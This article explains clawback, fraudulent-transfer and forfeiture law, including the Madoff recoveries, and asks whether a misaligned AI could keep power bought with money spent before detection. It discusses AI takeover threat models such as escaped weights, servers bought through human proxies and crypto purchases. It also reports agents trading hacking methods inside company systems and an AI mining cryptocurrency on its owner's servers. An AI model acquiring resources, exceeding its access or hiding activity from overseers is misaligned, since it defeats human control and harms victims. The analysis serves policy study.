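# Clawback and forfeiture of wealth already spent or passed to third parties

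## The objection that money spent early is safe

Clawback is the legal recovery of money or property from someone who has already received it. Courts order it mostly after frauds and bankruptcies, when the person who owes the money has little left and other people hold what he paid out or gave away. Forfeiture is a related power that lets the state permanently take property because of its link to an offence. Legislators and judges developed both with human beings in mind, such as swindlers who pay old investors with new investors' money, debtors who sign their houses over to relatives, and smugglers who use boats to carry contraband.

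Writers on artificial intelligence have recently raised a question that depends on the same law. Suppose a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users do not want, obtained a great deal of money. Could it turn the money into lasting power, or could people take that power away once they understood that the system was misaligned? A human fraudster raises the same question on a smaller scale, and nearly all the evidence comes from human cases. Here, "the spender" means the actor, human or AI, whose money others try to recover after the actor has paid it out.

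### Money as a claim on other people

A bank balance is a record that a bank owes somebody a sum. The holder can buy things with it only while the bank pays out, sellers accept the payment and courts enforce the deal. Banknotes and gold are harder to cancel, but they too are useful only if somebody accepts them. So if banks, courts and sellers all come to regard an actor as hostile, they can make its fortune useless by refusing to deal with the actor, without physically seizing anything.

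*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) applies a version of this reasoning to an AI that escapes its owners by copying its weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) to a hidden server. The paper compares the file to DNA in a test tube because it does nothing until someone runs it, and running it takes computing power, which costs money. In the proposed system, AIs would hold property only through registered companies, and an escaped copy without one would be "unbanked". Someone could still sell computing power to the copy, but without the legal protection that comes with a registered customer.

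Cryptocurrency removes the bank that could block a payment, but spending it still requires a willing seller. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) lists what an agent could do with it: rent virtual machines and install copies of itself on them, buy computing to train other models, and buy weapons on the dark web. Each of these purchases has a seller who can refuse, though cryptocurrency makes it easier for the seller not to know who the customer is. That is a real loss of control, but a smaller one than if the agent could use the money without anyone's cooperation.

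The argument also assumes that the people who refuse still matter. The essay *on owning galaxies* raises the opposite possibility, that powerful AIs recognise property among themselves but have no interest in upholding human claims. In that case, human wealth would lose its value.

### The objection, step by step

All of this concerns money that the actor still has. A competent spender, the objection goes, will not have it any more. Written out as an argument:

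1. Others recognise the spender as hostile only late.
2. By then the spender has exchanged the money for something else.
3. What it bought works without anyone's cooperation.
4. So the wealth keeps its value to the spender after banks, courts and sellers have turned against it.

Nobody seems to have published the objection in exactly this form. The closest argument is in Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, in which hostile AIs obtain property and servers safe from shutdown. Human allies might rent the servers and buy the land in their own names, so that the AIs' headquarters is officially human property. The headquarters then grows as the AIs earn money and buy more, while the scale of the threat stays unclear.

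The question comes up most directly in the debate over whether AIs should own property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AIs hold property, make contracts and sue for wrongful harm, so that humans and AIs have more to gain from trade than from conflict. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, makes the related argument that AIs that have come to rely on the property system will be reluctant to wreck it by robbing people. One worry about such schemes is the "treacherous turn", where an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. One reply from Arbel and colleagues is that courts could confiscate the assets of a misaligned AI's company, but this works only if there are still assets within a court's reach when the turn comes.

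Of the objection's premises, late recognition is the easiest to believe. Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents traded hacking methods inside the company's systems over roughly two months. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), it took an outage to prompt the investigation that exposed them. Those agents were hacking rather than spending, but their case shows that detection can be slow. A case at Alibaba points the other way. Currency's *AI spending money* (2026) recounts that a security alarm went off in the company's cloud division in late 2025, and engineers took it for a break-in before learning that the company's own AI was using the servers to mine cryptocurrency. In that case, taking resources exposed the AI. Buying a building full of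 servers would also attract attention.

Recognition requires working out who was responsible, as well as noticing that something is wrong. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 that asks an AI to speed up its internet connection. The AI makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later, the FBI comes to the house to investigate an intrusion into a defence contractor's network. By then, some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the intrusion. A spender with money to hide could create similar confusion deliberately. Its more basic advantage is that it knows its own intentions before anyone else does and can choose when to spend.

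It is also plausible that most of the money will have been exchanged by then. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes software that collects payments, pays its own server bills and invests in improving itself, with no human involved. But every dollar the software spends goes to someone else, who can often be found and often has a reason to respond to a court.

The objection depends mostly on the idea that the purchases work without anyone's cooperation. AI chips are the best candidate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls them the "currency of economic power", since a collection of capable AI agents running on them can rival a skilled workforce. Unlike currency, a chip is useful whether or not anyone else accepts it. But it needs electricity, cooling and a network connection, and it sits in a building on land that some government controls. Karnofsky grants that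 people could unplug the servers but thinks this should give little comfort, because a large population of AIs would probably find a way to be secure, by hiding or by becoming dangerous enough that humans hesitate to attack. That may be right, but the protection would then come from secrecy and force, which would protect a vault of gold just as well, so having spent the money early adds little.

Other purchases, such as last month's electricity, are complete and need no further cooperation. Lawyers use the term dissipation for spending on things that leave nothing to trace, such as food or services. Nobody can recover dissipated money, including the spender, who is left with whatever the purchase helped to produce. For electricity, that might be a trained model worth more than the bill, or it might be nothing. The conclusion therefore has to be checked for each purchase and does not follow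 for a fortune as a whole.

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) presents a small model that helps show how much of the money spent early would have to survive clawback for the objection to hold. An AI wants zinc that humans own. It can trade for the zinc and earn E, or steal it and earn a larger amount, S. If the humans respond to the theft, they retake the zinc and impose penalties such as fines or caps on electricity and computing, leaving the AI with a loss, −P. An AI that expects a response will therefore trade, and humans will respond whenever responding costs them less than tolerating the theft.

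In Thompson's example, the humans always get the zinc back. If the AI has already used it, and a fraction k of the theft's value survives the response, the AI's payoff is kS − P. The threat stops deterring theft once k is greater than (E + P)/S. If stealing is worth 100 (S), trading is worth 20 (E) and the penalty is 30 (P), the threshold is one half. The AI then does better by stealing than by trading if it keeps more than half the value, so the humans can deter it without recovering everything. Heavier penalties raise the threshold, so they can make up for poor recovery. Neither penalties nor recovery would deter an AI far stronger than any government, which Thompson treats as beyond sanction.

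### Compensation and power

Whether the victims get their money back is a separate question from whether the spender keeps the power that money bought.

Suppose a spender has given $5m to a charity and a court makes the charity repay it. The victims gain $5m, but the spender had already given the money away, so it loses nothing except perhaps some goodwill. If soldiers instead destroy the spender's data centre, the victims get nothing and the spender may be unable to continue operating. An insurer could pay every victim in full without affecting the spender.

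In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks what must be true for empowering AI to disempower humans, and uses philosophers' distinction between power *to* do things and power *over* others. An AI that spends money on servers gains power to do things, but people can switch the servers off. If it gives money to politicians, it may gain influence over people, and that influence may last even after a court orders the money repaid, because the politicians may still be grateful.

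Bankruptcy law is concerned with compensation, and most of the available figures measure that. A high recovery rate is good for victims, but it can be almost worthless as evidence about power unless one knows which assets the money came from.

### Whom or what to pursue

The people trying to recover the money are usually creditors, meaning anyone the spender owes money, including the victims of a fraud. A spender is insolvent if it owes more than it owns or cannot pay its debts when they fall due. When an insolvent spender goes into bankruptcy, a trustee takes charge of its property, recovers what it should not have paid out, and divides the proceeds among the creditors.

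A legal action can be against a person or against a thing. In an action against a person, the plaintiff asks a court to order that person to pay or to hand something over. This often ends in a money judgment, which is an order to pay a sum from whatever the person owns. In an action against a thing, called *in rem*, the plaintiff asks the court to decide who owns the thing, regardless of who has it. The government can also freeze or forfeit property. Freezing stops the holder from selling or moving the property but doesn't change who owns it, while forfeiture permanently transfers ownership to the state.

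With these tools a pursuer can go after the recipient of the money, whatever the money bought, or the spender's other property. Courts can undo a fraudulent transfer, which is a payment or gift meant to defeat creditors, or one that an insolvent payer made for too little in return. They generally spare a recipient who gave fair value and had no reason to suspect wrongdoing. One reason may be that people stop working and investing when they think someone may take their property, as Assadi argues in his interview. He cites Russia after 1917, where industrial output fell by 80% once the Bolsheviks had confiscated nearly all the land and factories. But Russia was also in a civil war, and clawing back a payment is far less disruptive than a revolution. Still, a power company that had to refund the electricity bills of every criminal it served would need to investigate all its customers.

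AI adds a difficulty to reaching the spender's other property, because it may be unclear who the spender is in law. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that there was no clear answer. Where a company runs the agent, victims can at least try suing the company, but Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that this does not cover agents with no owner. When Argentina's President Milei proposed letting AI agents own corporations, the historian Yuval Noah Harari asked what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to lock up (cited in Pearson, *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*).

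One possible solution is to give the agent a legal existence so that it can be sued. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a Delaware proposal for a supervised legal entity through which an AI agent could own property and be a defendant. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, think that granting AI personhood would be disastrous. Fagan would treat an ownerless AI as property, so that someone pursuing the money could also take the AI that spent it. If the AI runs on a cloud company's servers and nobody can trace an owner, the first party to gain decrypted access and take custody would own it, with a bounty if the AI is worth too little to justify the effort.

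### A $100m example

Suppose a spender, human or AI, obtains $100m by fraud and disposes of $90m before anyone detects the fraud. The remaining $10m sits in a bank account with money the spender earned honestly.

| Use of the money | Amount | What exists afterwards | Where a pursuer can look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and a building | $40m | The machines, the building and its land | The things bought |
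| Electricity, wages and rented computing, at market price | $25m | Whatever the work produced | The spender's other property |
| Gifts to political groups and charities | $15m | Money the groups still hold, and campaigns they have already run | The recipients |
| Payments to an early investor | $10m | Money in the investor's hands | The recipient |
| Mixed bank account | $10m | A balance, part clean and part not | The account |

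The trustee in the Bernard Madoff bankruptcy has spent years pursuing payments like those to the early investor. The dollars in the mixed account cannot be told apart, so it calls for tracing, the rules courts use to identify what misused money has turned into.

Four of the five rows list a recipient, a thing or an account from which money could be recovered. They total at most $75m, and the amount recovered may be lower because used servers rarely sell for what they cost and a political group may have spent its gift. The other $25m went to the power company, the staff and the computing firm, which gave fair value for it, and nobody can return the electricity or the hours worked. The victims will not recover that $25m unless the spender has other property, such as the clean money in the account.

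The rows rank differently by their effect on the spender's power. Recovering the investor's $10m doesn't affect that power, but losing the servers reduces it a great deal. The $25m could be the most important item or the least, depending on what the staff and computers produced with it and whether anyone can take that away.

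## How courts undo payments to other people, and who may keep them

Roman creditors could recover property that a debtor had transferred to cheat them. Under the *actio Pauliana*, a buyer had to return the property only if he had known about the fraud, while someone who had innocently received a gift had to return whatever he still had of it. Most legal systems still treat buyers better than recipients of gifts, because a buyer who has to return property loses the money he paid for it, while the recipient of a gift loses only a windfall.

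In 1571 the English Parliament passed a statute that made transfers intended to "hinder, delay, or defraud" creditors void against them. The US Senate's report on the modern American rule, in GovInfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, traces the rule to this statute, and the phrase is still in use.

The best-known early case, from 1601, concerned a farmer named Pierce who owed money to two men. When one of them sued, Pierce secretly signed all his goods over to the other, Twyne, but kept his sheep and went on shearing and marking them as his own. The transfer was not a pure gift, since Pierce did owe Twyne money. The judges still held it fraudulent because Pierce had signed away everything he owned, in secret, during a lawsuit, and had then kept using the goods.

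### What a trustee must prove

In American bankruptcies, the trustee sues to undo these payments. Whoever made them is the debtor, and anyone who received property from the debtor is a transferee. Under section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code, the trustee can undo a transfer by proving either that the debtor meant to keep creditors from collecting, or that the debtor got too little in return while in financial trouble.

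To prove actual intent under section 548, the trustee must show that the debtor meant to hinder, delay or defraud someone it owed money to, either at the time of the transfer or later. The trustee can rely on the section even if the debtor moved its money out of reach a month before running up the debts.

Debtors seldom admit their intent, so judges infer it from circumstances that lawyers call badges of fraud, none of which is conclusive on its own. Typical badges are a transfer to a relative or business associate, a price far below the property's value, secrecy, a pending or threatened lawsuit, and insolvency soon afterwards. Another is that the debtor went on using the property, as Pierce did with his sheep.

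Since judges look at conduct, they could apply this test to an AI without settling what goes on inside it. Some might still hesitate to attribute an intention to software, but they would not have to if the trustee relied on constructive fraud, which requires no bad intent. The trustee must show that the debtor received less than "reasonably equivalent value" and that it was already insolvent, became insolvent because of the transfer, was left with unreasonably little capital for its business, or expected to run up debts it could not pay. This rule can apply to honest people. If parents sign their house over to an adult child to simplify the inheritance and then go bankrupt, the trustee may end up selling the house.

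Fraudsters usually meet the insolvency test because they owe back everything they took. The spender in the earlier example has $100m from fraud, all of which it owes to its victims, and some honestly earned money. Spending $40m on servers and a building at a fair price doesn't change the balance, since it now owns things worth $40m. Giving away $15m reduces its assets but not its debts, so the gifts make it insolvent unless it had at least $15m of honest money. If it had already used up $25m of electricity, labour and computing and had nothing of value left from them, it would have needed $40m.

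### How far back a trustee can go

The look-back period is how long before the bankruptcy a transfer can have been made and still be challenged. Its length depends on which power the trustee uses.

| Provision of the Bankruptcy Code | Transfers it covers | Look-back period |
|---|---|---|
| Section 548 | Transfers with actual intent, and constructively fraudulent ones | Two years |
| Section 548(e) | Transfers with actual intent into a trust that the debtor set up for its own benefit | Ten years |
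| Section 544(b) | Transfers that a creditor could undo under state law | Usually four years |
| Section 547 | Payments that favour one existing creditor over the others | 90 days, or one year for insiders |

The two-year period was one year until Congress extended it in 2005. It is counted back from the day of the bankruptcy filing, not from the day the fraud is discovered, so victims have a reason to get the debtor into bankruptcy quickly once they learn of it. According to Counsel Stack's *11 U.S.C. § 546*, the trustee generally has two years to sue once the case begins, or a little longer if the court appoints the first trustee late in that period. The trustee cannot sue after the case has closed.

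Under section 544(b), the trustee may undo a transfer that is "voidable under applicable law by a creditor holding an unsecured claim" (FindLaw, *11 U.S.C. § 544*). The applicable law is usually a state's fraudulent-transfer statute. The trustee has to identify a real creditor who could have brought the case, and gets no greater rights than that creditor had. Some bankruptcy courts have let trustees use the rights of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, which generally has ten years to collect a tax debt. Many states also allow a suit over intentional fraud within a year of when the creditor could reasonably have discovered it, even after the four years have passed.

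Hiding a transfer can also make it easier to undo. Suppose a debtor signs a deed giving land to a friend, who never records it. Under section 548(d), the gift does not count as made while an honest buyer who knew nothing of the deed could still get good title from the debtor. If the deed is still unrecorded when the bankruptcy begins, the law treats the gift as made immediately beforehand, however old the deed is.

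Even so, these limits favour a spender that can delay its bankruptcy. In most states, a trustee could do little about a gift that the spender made openly six years before bankruptcy, even if the spender was insolvent at the time.

### First and later recipients

A trustee who undoes a transfer must still use section 550 (full text on FindLaw) to get the money back. The trustee can recover from the initial transferee, from anyone the transfer was meant to benefit, or from a subsequent transferee (someone who got the property from an earlier recipient). The trustee can collect only once in total, and has at most a year after undoing the transfer to start the recovery action.

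The trustee recovers the property or, if the court so orders, its value, so an initial transferee who has spent the money still owes it. If a charity received $2m and spent it on salaries, the court can order it to pay $2m from its other funds. This is better for the victims than having to find the original dollars, but it helps little if the charity has no other funds.

The trustee cannot recover from a subsequent transferee (someone who received the property from an earlier recipient) if that person gave value, acted in good faith and did not know that the original transfer could be challenged. Nor can the trustee recover from anyone who later receives the property from that person in good faith, even as a present. Suppose the charity spends $100,000 of the gift on leaflets and grants another $100,000 to a smaller charity. If the printer acted in good faith and did not know the gift could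 be challenged, he keeps the money. If he gives it to his daughter, she may keep it too, as long as she accepts it in good faith. The smaller charity may have to pay the trustee because it gave nothing in return for its grant.

The American rule has a gap when a recipient turns the property into something else before passing it on. Patterson Belknap, a law firm, describes a case in which a trustee sued two law firms that had received money originating in a fraudulent transfer. The bankruptcy court let the case go ahead because the firms had received the proceeds of the transfer. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit reversed, holding that section 550 covers people who received the transferred property itself. A trustee can still get a money judgment against the initial transferee, but it may be worthless by then.

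### The English rule and *El-Husseiny v Invest Bank*

Section 423 of the *Insolvency Act 1986* lets English courts undo a gift, or a sale for significantly less than the asset is worth, if the person made it to put assets beyond the reach of someone who has a claim or may one day have one. The transfer need not have happened within a fixed period before a bankruptcy, and no bankruptcy is required, but general time limits on lawsuits still apply. A victim can apply directly to the court, and the application counts as made on behalf of every victim.

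The court can then make whatever order it thinks fit to restore the earlier position. It can order a recipient to hand over the property or the proceeds of its sale, so the gap in the American rule is narrower here. Someone who bought the property from the recipient in good faith, for value and without notice of the circumstances may keep it. A recipient who dealt directly with the debtor does not have this defence, but he does not need it if he paid a fair price, because the section then does not apply.

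In 2025 the UK Supreme Court decided whether a debtor could avoid section 423 by holding property through a company. According to the court's summary of *El-Husseiny and another (Appellants) v Invest Bank PSC (Respondent)* (2025), Invest Bank had an Abu Dhabi judgment against a Mr El-Husseini for about £20m and wanted to enforce it against valuable houses in London. One of them belonged to Marquee Holdings, a company whose shares were all owned by Mr El-Husseini. In June 2017 Marquee transferred the house to his son Ziad, who paid nothing. The bank said Mr El-Husseini had arranged this to defeat its claim. He still had his shares, but they were now worth little or nothing.

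Mr El-Husseini's sons argued that section 423 covers only property that the debtor himself owns. They pointed out that a person can only give away his own property, and said the rest of the definition should be read the same way. The five judges unanimously disagreed, holding that the wording contains no such limit and that reading one in would seriously undermine the section's purpose. On the bank's account, Mr El-Husseini had agreed with Ziad to make the company hand over the house and had received nothing in return, which was enough to meet the definition.

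That ruling helps anyone pursuing a spender that acts through companies, as a wealthy AI probably would, but the bank had already lost on the facts. While the Supreme Court was considering the legal point, Mr Justice Calver held a four-week trial and found that Mr El-Husseini did not have the purpose the bank alleged. Wilberforce Chambers' *Invest Bank P.S.C. v El-Husseini & Ors* (2024) describes his reasoning. He treated the allegation as one of serious wrongdoing that needed cogent evidence. Mr El-Husseini had stopped taking part in the case and never testified, but the judge declined to hold his absence against him. Mr El-Husseini had told his advisers several times that he wanted "asset protection", but the judge accepted that the phrase could mean several things.

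A later High Court judge described section 423 in less grave terms, saying that it "is not founded in fraud" despite its heading (Hill, 2025, *Transactions defrauding Creditors*). The applicant must still prove a purpose, and Invest Bank could not do so even though the transfers were within a family and a defendant was absent. One Essex Court's *The Invest Bank litigation finally comes to an end* puts the costs of three early hearings alone at almost £2m, and the parties were still arguing over them in November 2025.

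English law makes transfers easier to undo once the debtor has gone into formal insolvency. Sections 238 and 339 of the same Act also cover gifts and sales at an undervalue, but don't require proof of purpose. The look-back period is two years for companies and five for individuals.

### Honest sellers

Even when a trustee proves that the debtor acted fraudulently, a recipient may have a defence of good faith for value under section 548(c). If he gave value and had no reason to suspect wrongdoing, he may keep what he received, up to the value he gave. If a computing company innocently charged $12m for work worth $9m, it would keep $9m and might have to repay $3m. Value includes the payment of an existing debt, but not a promise to support the debtor in future.

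The defence requires a recipient to have both acted in good faith and given value. A charity that knew nothing about the fraud fails this test because it gave no value, and a dealer who charged the market price fails it if he knew that the buyer was hiding money from creditors. Much of the litigation after Madoff's fraud concerned how many warning signs a recipient may overlook before he loses the defence.

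Leaving the dealings to an agent does not protect a recipient. Jones Day's *Imputation of Agent's Knowledge to Transferee in Bankruptcy Avoidance Litigation Defeats Good-Faith* (2024) discusses a ruling in which a recipient lost the good-faith defence because its agent's knowledge was attributed to it. Otherwise, a buyer could keep the defence by hiring agents and not learning what they knew.

The rule is fair to sellers and spares them from investigating every customer, an expense that would fall mostly on honest buyers.

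### Money that has changed hands

The protection is older and stronger for cash. In December 1756 a robber stole a banknote from the English mail. The next day an innkeeper named Miller accepted it for full value in the ordinary course of business, without knowing where it had come from. When he presented the note at the Bank of England, a clerk named Race refused to pay him or return it.

In *Miller v Race* (1758), Lord Mansfield ruled for the innkeeper because the stolen note had passed as currency. If everyone who accepted money had to worry about its previous owners, it would stop working as money. Lawyers had sometimes explained such results by saying that money has no earmark, meaning that the owner of stolen money cannot pick it out from other money. Mansfield thought this was the wrong reason, and the owner of this note could identify it.

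This protection goes further than the defence under section 548(c), because someone who took the money honestly and for value can keep it even against its true owner. A trustee challenging a fraudulent transfer is trying to recover a payment made with the debtor's own money, whereas the victim of the mail robbery had owned the very note that Miller was holding. The protection does not cover the thief or anyone who receives the money from the thief as a gift.

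The law is moving towards treating cryptocurrency the same way. A 2022 revision of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states can adopt, protects people who acquire many kinds of digital asset for value and without notice of someone else's claim. Where it applies, a computing company that accepts cryptocurrency from a customer is in much the same position as the innkeeper.

### Payments for securities

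Congress protects payments in the securities markets more broadly than ordinary sales. Section 546(e) of the Bankruptcy Code, called the safe harbour, covers payments that settle trades in shares and other securities, margin payments (deposits traders make against possible losses), and transfers connected with a securities contract. The transfer must have been made by, to or for the benefit of a bank, stockbroker or similar firm. When the safe harbour applies, the recipient need not have given fair value.

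*Merit Management v. FTI Consulting* (2018), a US Supreme Court decision reproduced by FindLaw, gives the history of the safe harbour. In 1975 a court allowed a trustee to pursue a clearing association for more than $12m in margin payments from a bankrupt commodity broker, even though the association said it had only passed the money along. Congress created the first version of the safe harbour in 1978 and widened it in 1982, 1984, 2005 and 2006. The concern was that one firm's failure could spread if a trustee could reopen trades that many other firms had relied on.

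*Merit* arose from a contest for a licence to run a racetrack in Pennsylvania. A company called Valley View agreed to buy its rival's shares for $55m, got the licence, and then went bankrupt without opening its planned casino. One of the rival's shareholders, Merit, had received $16.5m. The trustee argued that Valley View had been insolvent and had paid far too much for the shares. Merit was not a bank, but it claimed the safe harbour because the money had passed from one bank to another on its way to Merit.

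The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument, which would have protected nearly every large payment for shares, since nearly all of them go through banks. It held that where A pays D through B and C, a court should look only at the payment from A to D, because that is the one the trustee wants to undo. In 2019, however, the federal appeals court in New York protected shareholders in the buyout of the Tribune newspaper company on different grounds. It reasoned that Tribune had been the customer of a bank acting as its agent, and that the Code's definition of a financial institution includes such customers.

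Judges still require defendants to show that the safe harbour applies. *§ 546(e)*, a set of case summaries from the American Bankruptcy Institute, describes an August 2025 ruling by a bankruptcy court in Delaware. The court refused to dismiss before trial a claim against the former parent of Mallinckrodt, a drug company, over Mallinckrodt's spin-off, because the parent had not established that the separation agreement was a securities contract.

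The safe harbour's exception for actual intent applies only to claims under section 548, which has a two-year limit. The safe harbour still blocks claims that use state law through section 544(b), including claims of deliberate fraud. The trustee therefore cannot recover a covered securities payment that falls outside the two-year limit, even if the debtor made it to cheat creditors. The Madoff trustee lost several years' worth of claims because of this restriction.

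### Charities, in part

Charities can keep some donations even though they gave nothing in return. A trustee cannot use constructive fraud to undo a gift to a qualifying charity if it was no more than 15% of the donor's gross income for that year. A larger gift is also protected if it was consistent with the donor's usual giving. Someone with a gross income of $200,000 can give away $30,000 while insolvent, and the charity can keep it. Congress extended the same protection to claims that a trustee brings under state law.

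The exception does not help a charity when the trustee proves actual intent under section 548. It also covers only cash and financial instruments from a "natural person", meaning a human being, so a donation from a company or, as the law stands, an AI would not qualify. A gift to a group that campaigns for political candidates would not qualify either, because such groups do not meet the tax code's definition of a charity.

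A human fraudster with $100m of stolen money might argue that the money counted as income, which would put the 15% ceiling at $15m. That would be an odd argument in court, and the trustee could answer it by proving that the gifts were part of an attempt to defeat creditors.

### The tax authority

The IRS can sometimes keep money that it would have to return if it were a private business. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Miller* (2025) describes the case that established this. All Resort Group, a Utah company, became insolvent in 2013. In 2014, two of its shareholders used about $145,000 of the company's money to pay their own taxes, and the company got nothing in return. It filed for bankruptcy in 2017.

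By then the two-year period under section 548 had ended. The trustee instead used section 544(b) to invoke Utah's fraudulent-transfer law, which allowed four years, according to Ballotpedia's *United States v. Miller (2025)*. Three courts ruled for the trustee, but the Supreme Court reversed 8–1 in March 2025.

Both sides accepted that the payment was a fraudulent transfer but disagreed about sovereign immunity, the principle that nobody can sue the government without its consent. A trustee using section 544(b) needs a real creditor who could have undone the payment, and immunity would have defeated a creditor who sued the IRS under Utah law. Congress waived immunity for section 544 in section 106 of the Code. Justice Jackson, writing for the majority, held that this waiver lets a bankruptcy court hear the trustee's claim but does not remove immunity from the underlying Utah claim. The trustee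 therefore lost, because no creditor could have undone the payment.

Justice Gorsuch thought the majority had confused whether the payment was voidable with whether the government was immune. In his view, the payment was plainly voidable under Utah's statute. Immunity was a separate defence, which the government could raise against a private creditor in state court but had given up in bankruptcy. "No one disputes that a fraudulent transfer took place," he wrote (quoted in Law Week Colorado's *Court Opinions*). Love, in *Supreme Court Hands IRS Win Over Bankruptcy Trustee Clawback*, counts three appeals courts that had taken the same side as Gorsuch and one that had taken the other.

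Gorsuch's reading seems closer to what Congress intended. Mann recalls in *Justices validate IRS's right to retain fraudulent pre-bankruptcy tax payments* that Congress first waived immunity in bankruptcy in 1978. The Supreme Court found the wording too vague, and in 1994 Congress replaced it with a long list of sections, including 544. Congress will now have to legislate a third time if it wants the IRS to repay money like this. The majority answered that the waiver still has some effect, because trustees can use it to cancel tax liens that the government failed to record properly.

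The ruling's practical effect is fairly narrow. A trustee can still use section 548 to recover the same kind of payment if it was made within two years before the bankruptcy. Years before the ruling, the IRS had returned money to the Madoff estate in a settlement. All Resort Group's trustee can also pursue the shareholders who misused the money, as Bloomberg Government's *Justices Parse Bankruptcy Code and State Law in IRS Clawback Case* notes, though they may be less able to pay than the government. The spender would probably gain little power by paying other people's taxes.

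### The gifts and the suppliers in the $100m example

The trustee can recover the $15m in gifts if the spender made them within the look-back period. The political groups and charities gave nothing of value in return, so having acted honestly is no defence, and they owe the money even if they have spent it. For example, the spender might have given $9m in the two years before its bankruptcy, $4m in the year before that and $2m six years before bankruptcy. The trustee could claim the $9m under section 548 and the $4m under a typical state law, as long as some creditor could have brought the same claim. The $2m is probably lost unless a creditor could not reasonably have discovered the gift earlier. An English court could in principle reach all $15m, but the victims would have to prove the purpose that Invest Bank failed to prove.

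The power company, the staff and the computing firm charged market prices for the $25m they were paid, so there is no constructive fraud. Even if the trustee proves that the spender was trying to defeat its creditors, suppliers who knew nothing about it keep all the money under the defence of good faith for value.

But this defence belongs to the supplier, and the spender cannot use it to protect what it bought. In the $40m purchase of servers and buildings, the sellers keep the money, but the servers and buildings are now the spender's property, so the trustee can take them for the creditors without clawing anything back. If the spender first sells the servers to an honest buyer, the buyer keeps them and the trustee takes the sale price. However many times the spender trades at a fair price, it ends up holding something its creditors can claim, provided they can find it and a court has power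 over it.

Electricity and labour fit this reasoning less well. Courts generally compare the value on each side at the time of the exchange, so they treat a month of electricity as worth what the spender paid for it, even though creditors cannot sell it a month later. The law still protects the power company, because otherwise the company would in effect have to insure the spender's victims. The victims bear the loss, though they may have a claim to whatever the electricity helped to make, such as valuable software.

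A supplier's protection also depends on when it learned why the spender was paying. Before the spender's purpose is detected, the power company has no reason to refuse the sale, which makes early spending possible. Once the company knows that its customer is paying to keep money from creditors, it can no longer claim good faith and risks having to return later payments, even if it charged a fair price. After the bankruptcy begins, the trustee can use section 549 to undo most unauthorised payments from the spender's property without proving fraud. From then on, a supplier has a financial reason to stop dealing with the spender, whatever it thinks of the spender's aims.

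## The Madoff recoveries

The largest test of these rules began in December 2008, when Bernard Madoff told his sons that his investment business was a fraud. His firm, Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities, went into liquidation that month, with the lawyer Irving Picard as trustee. Picard is still recovering money from people the firm paid. Madoff pleaded guilty to eleven criminal counts, was sentenced to 150 years in prison and died in 2021.

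### How the money reached other investors

The organiser of a Ponzi scheme takes money to invest and uses it to pay people who invested earlier. Suppose a customer gives him $1m and he promises her 10% a year, but he invests none of it. A year later she asks for her $1.1m, and he pays her with her own $1m and $100,000 that somebody else has just deposited. That $100,000 is now gone, though the new customer's statement still shows it. The organiser can continue as long as new deposits cover withdrawals. When they no longer do, he has very little left, and people who withdrew in time hold much of what the last investors lost.

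*In re Bernard L. Madoff Inv. Sec. LLC* (2d Cir. 2011), a ruling by the federal appeals court in New York, describes how Madoff's fraud worked. Customers gave him complete control over their money. He told them he was buying shares in large American companies and using options to limit the risk, but he never made any trades for them. He looked up past share prices, picked dates on which a trade would have made money, and sent out statements recording those trades. A careful reader might have noticed that some trades were at prices outside the exchange's range for that day, and that the strategy would have needed an unrealistic number of options.

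Payments to earlier investors kept the fraud going, since customers who got their money promptly had little reason to complain. Clawing the payments back after 2008 helped the victims but could not undo the extra years of fraud that the payments had made possible.

### Deposits minus withdrawals

Before Picard could repay anyone, he had to decide how much each customer had lost. The final statements showed almost $64.8bn, nearly all of it imaginary or long gone. American law on failed brokers puts customers' property into a separate fund, and customers share it in proportion to their "net equity". Normally that means the value of the securities in the account, less anything the customer owes the broker. Madoff's customers had no securities, so Picard used what he called the net investment method:

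*Net equity = total cash deposited − total cash withdrawn*

Picard subtracted each customer's withdrawals from their deposits over the whole life of the account. Customers who deposited more than they withdrew are net losers and have a claim on the fund for the difference. Those who withdrew more than they deposited are net winners. They have no claim, and Picard can sue them for the excess.

Many customers objected and asked for the balance on their last statement. They had planned their finances around their statements and paid tax on the reported profits, and they argued that Congress had passed the law to protect such expectations.

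The court sided with Picard in August 2011. It pointed out that a trustee has to pay claims only so far as he can establish them, from the firm's books or otherwise, and the books showed that Madoff had bought nothing. The judges were also concerned with fairness among the victims, and quoted the bankruptcy court's remark that a dollar paid for a fictitious profit is "a dollar no longer available to pay claims for money actually invested".

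For example, suppose Anna and Ben each deposit $1m, and Madoff credits each of them with $2m of invented profit. Anna withdraws $1.5m, so her last statement shows $1.5m. Ben withdraws nothing, so his shows $3m. The trustee has $900,000 to share out. If he divided it in proportion to the last statements, Anna would get $300,000 and Ben $600,000. Anna would then have received $1.8m in total for her $1m deposit, while Ben would be $400,000 short of his. Under the net investment method, Ben gets the whole $900,000, and if the trustee recovers Anna's $500,000 profit, he can repay Ben's remaining $100,000.

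The judges expected trustees to use this method only rarely, because it counts only the cash transactions in an account's history. If a broker had actually bought the securities and then stolen them, the last account statement would usually be the better guide.

The method also disadvantages people who invested early. Someone who deposited $1m in 1985 and withdrew $1m in 2005 has a net equity of zero, although $1m bought much less in 2005 than in 1985. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American brokers, had wanted Picard to adjust for inflation. In 2015 the appeals court ruled out adjusting for inflation or interest (Picard, 2026, *Trustee's Thirty-Fifth Interim Report*).

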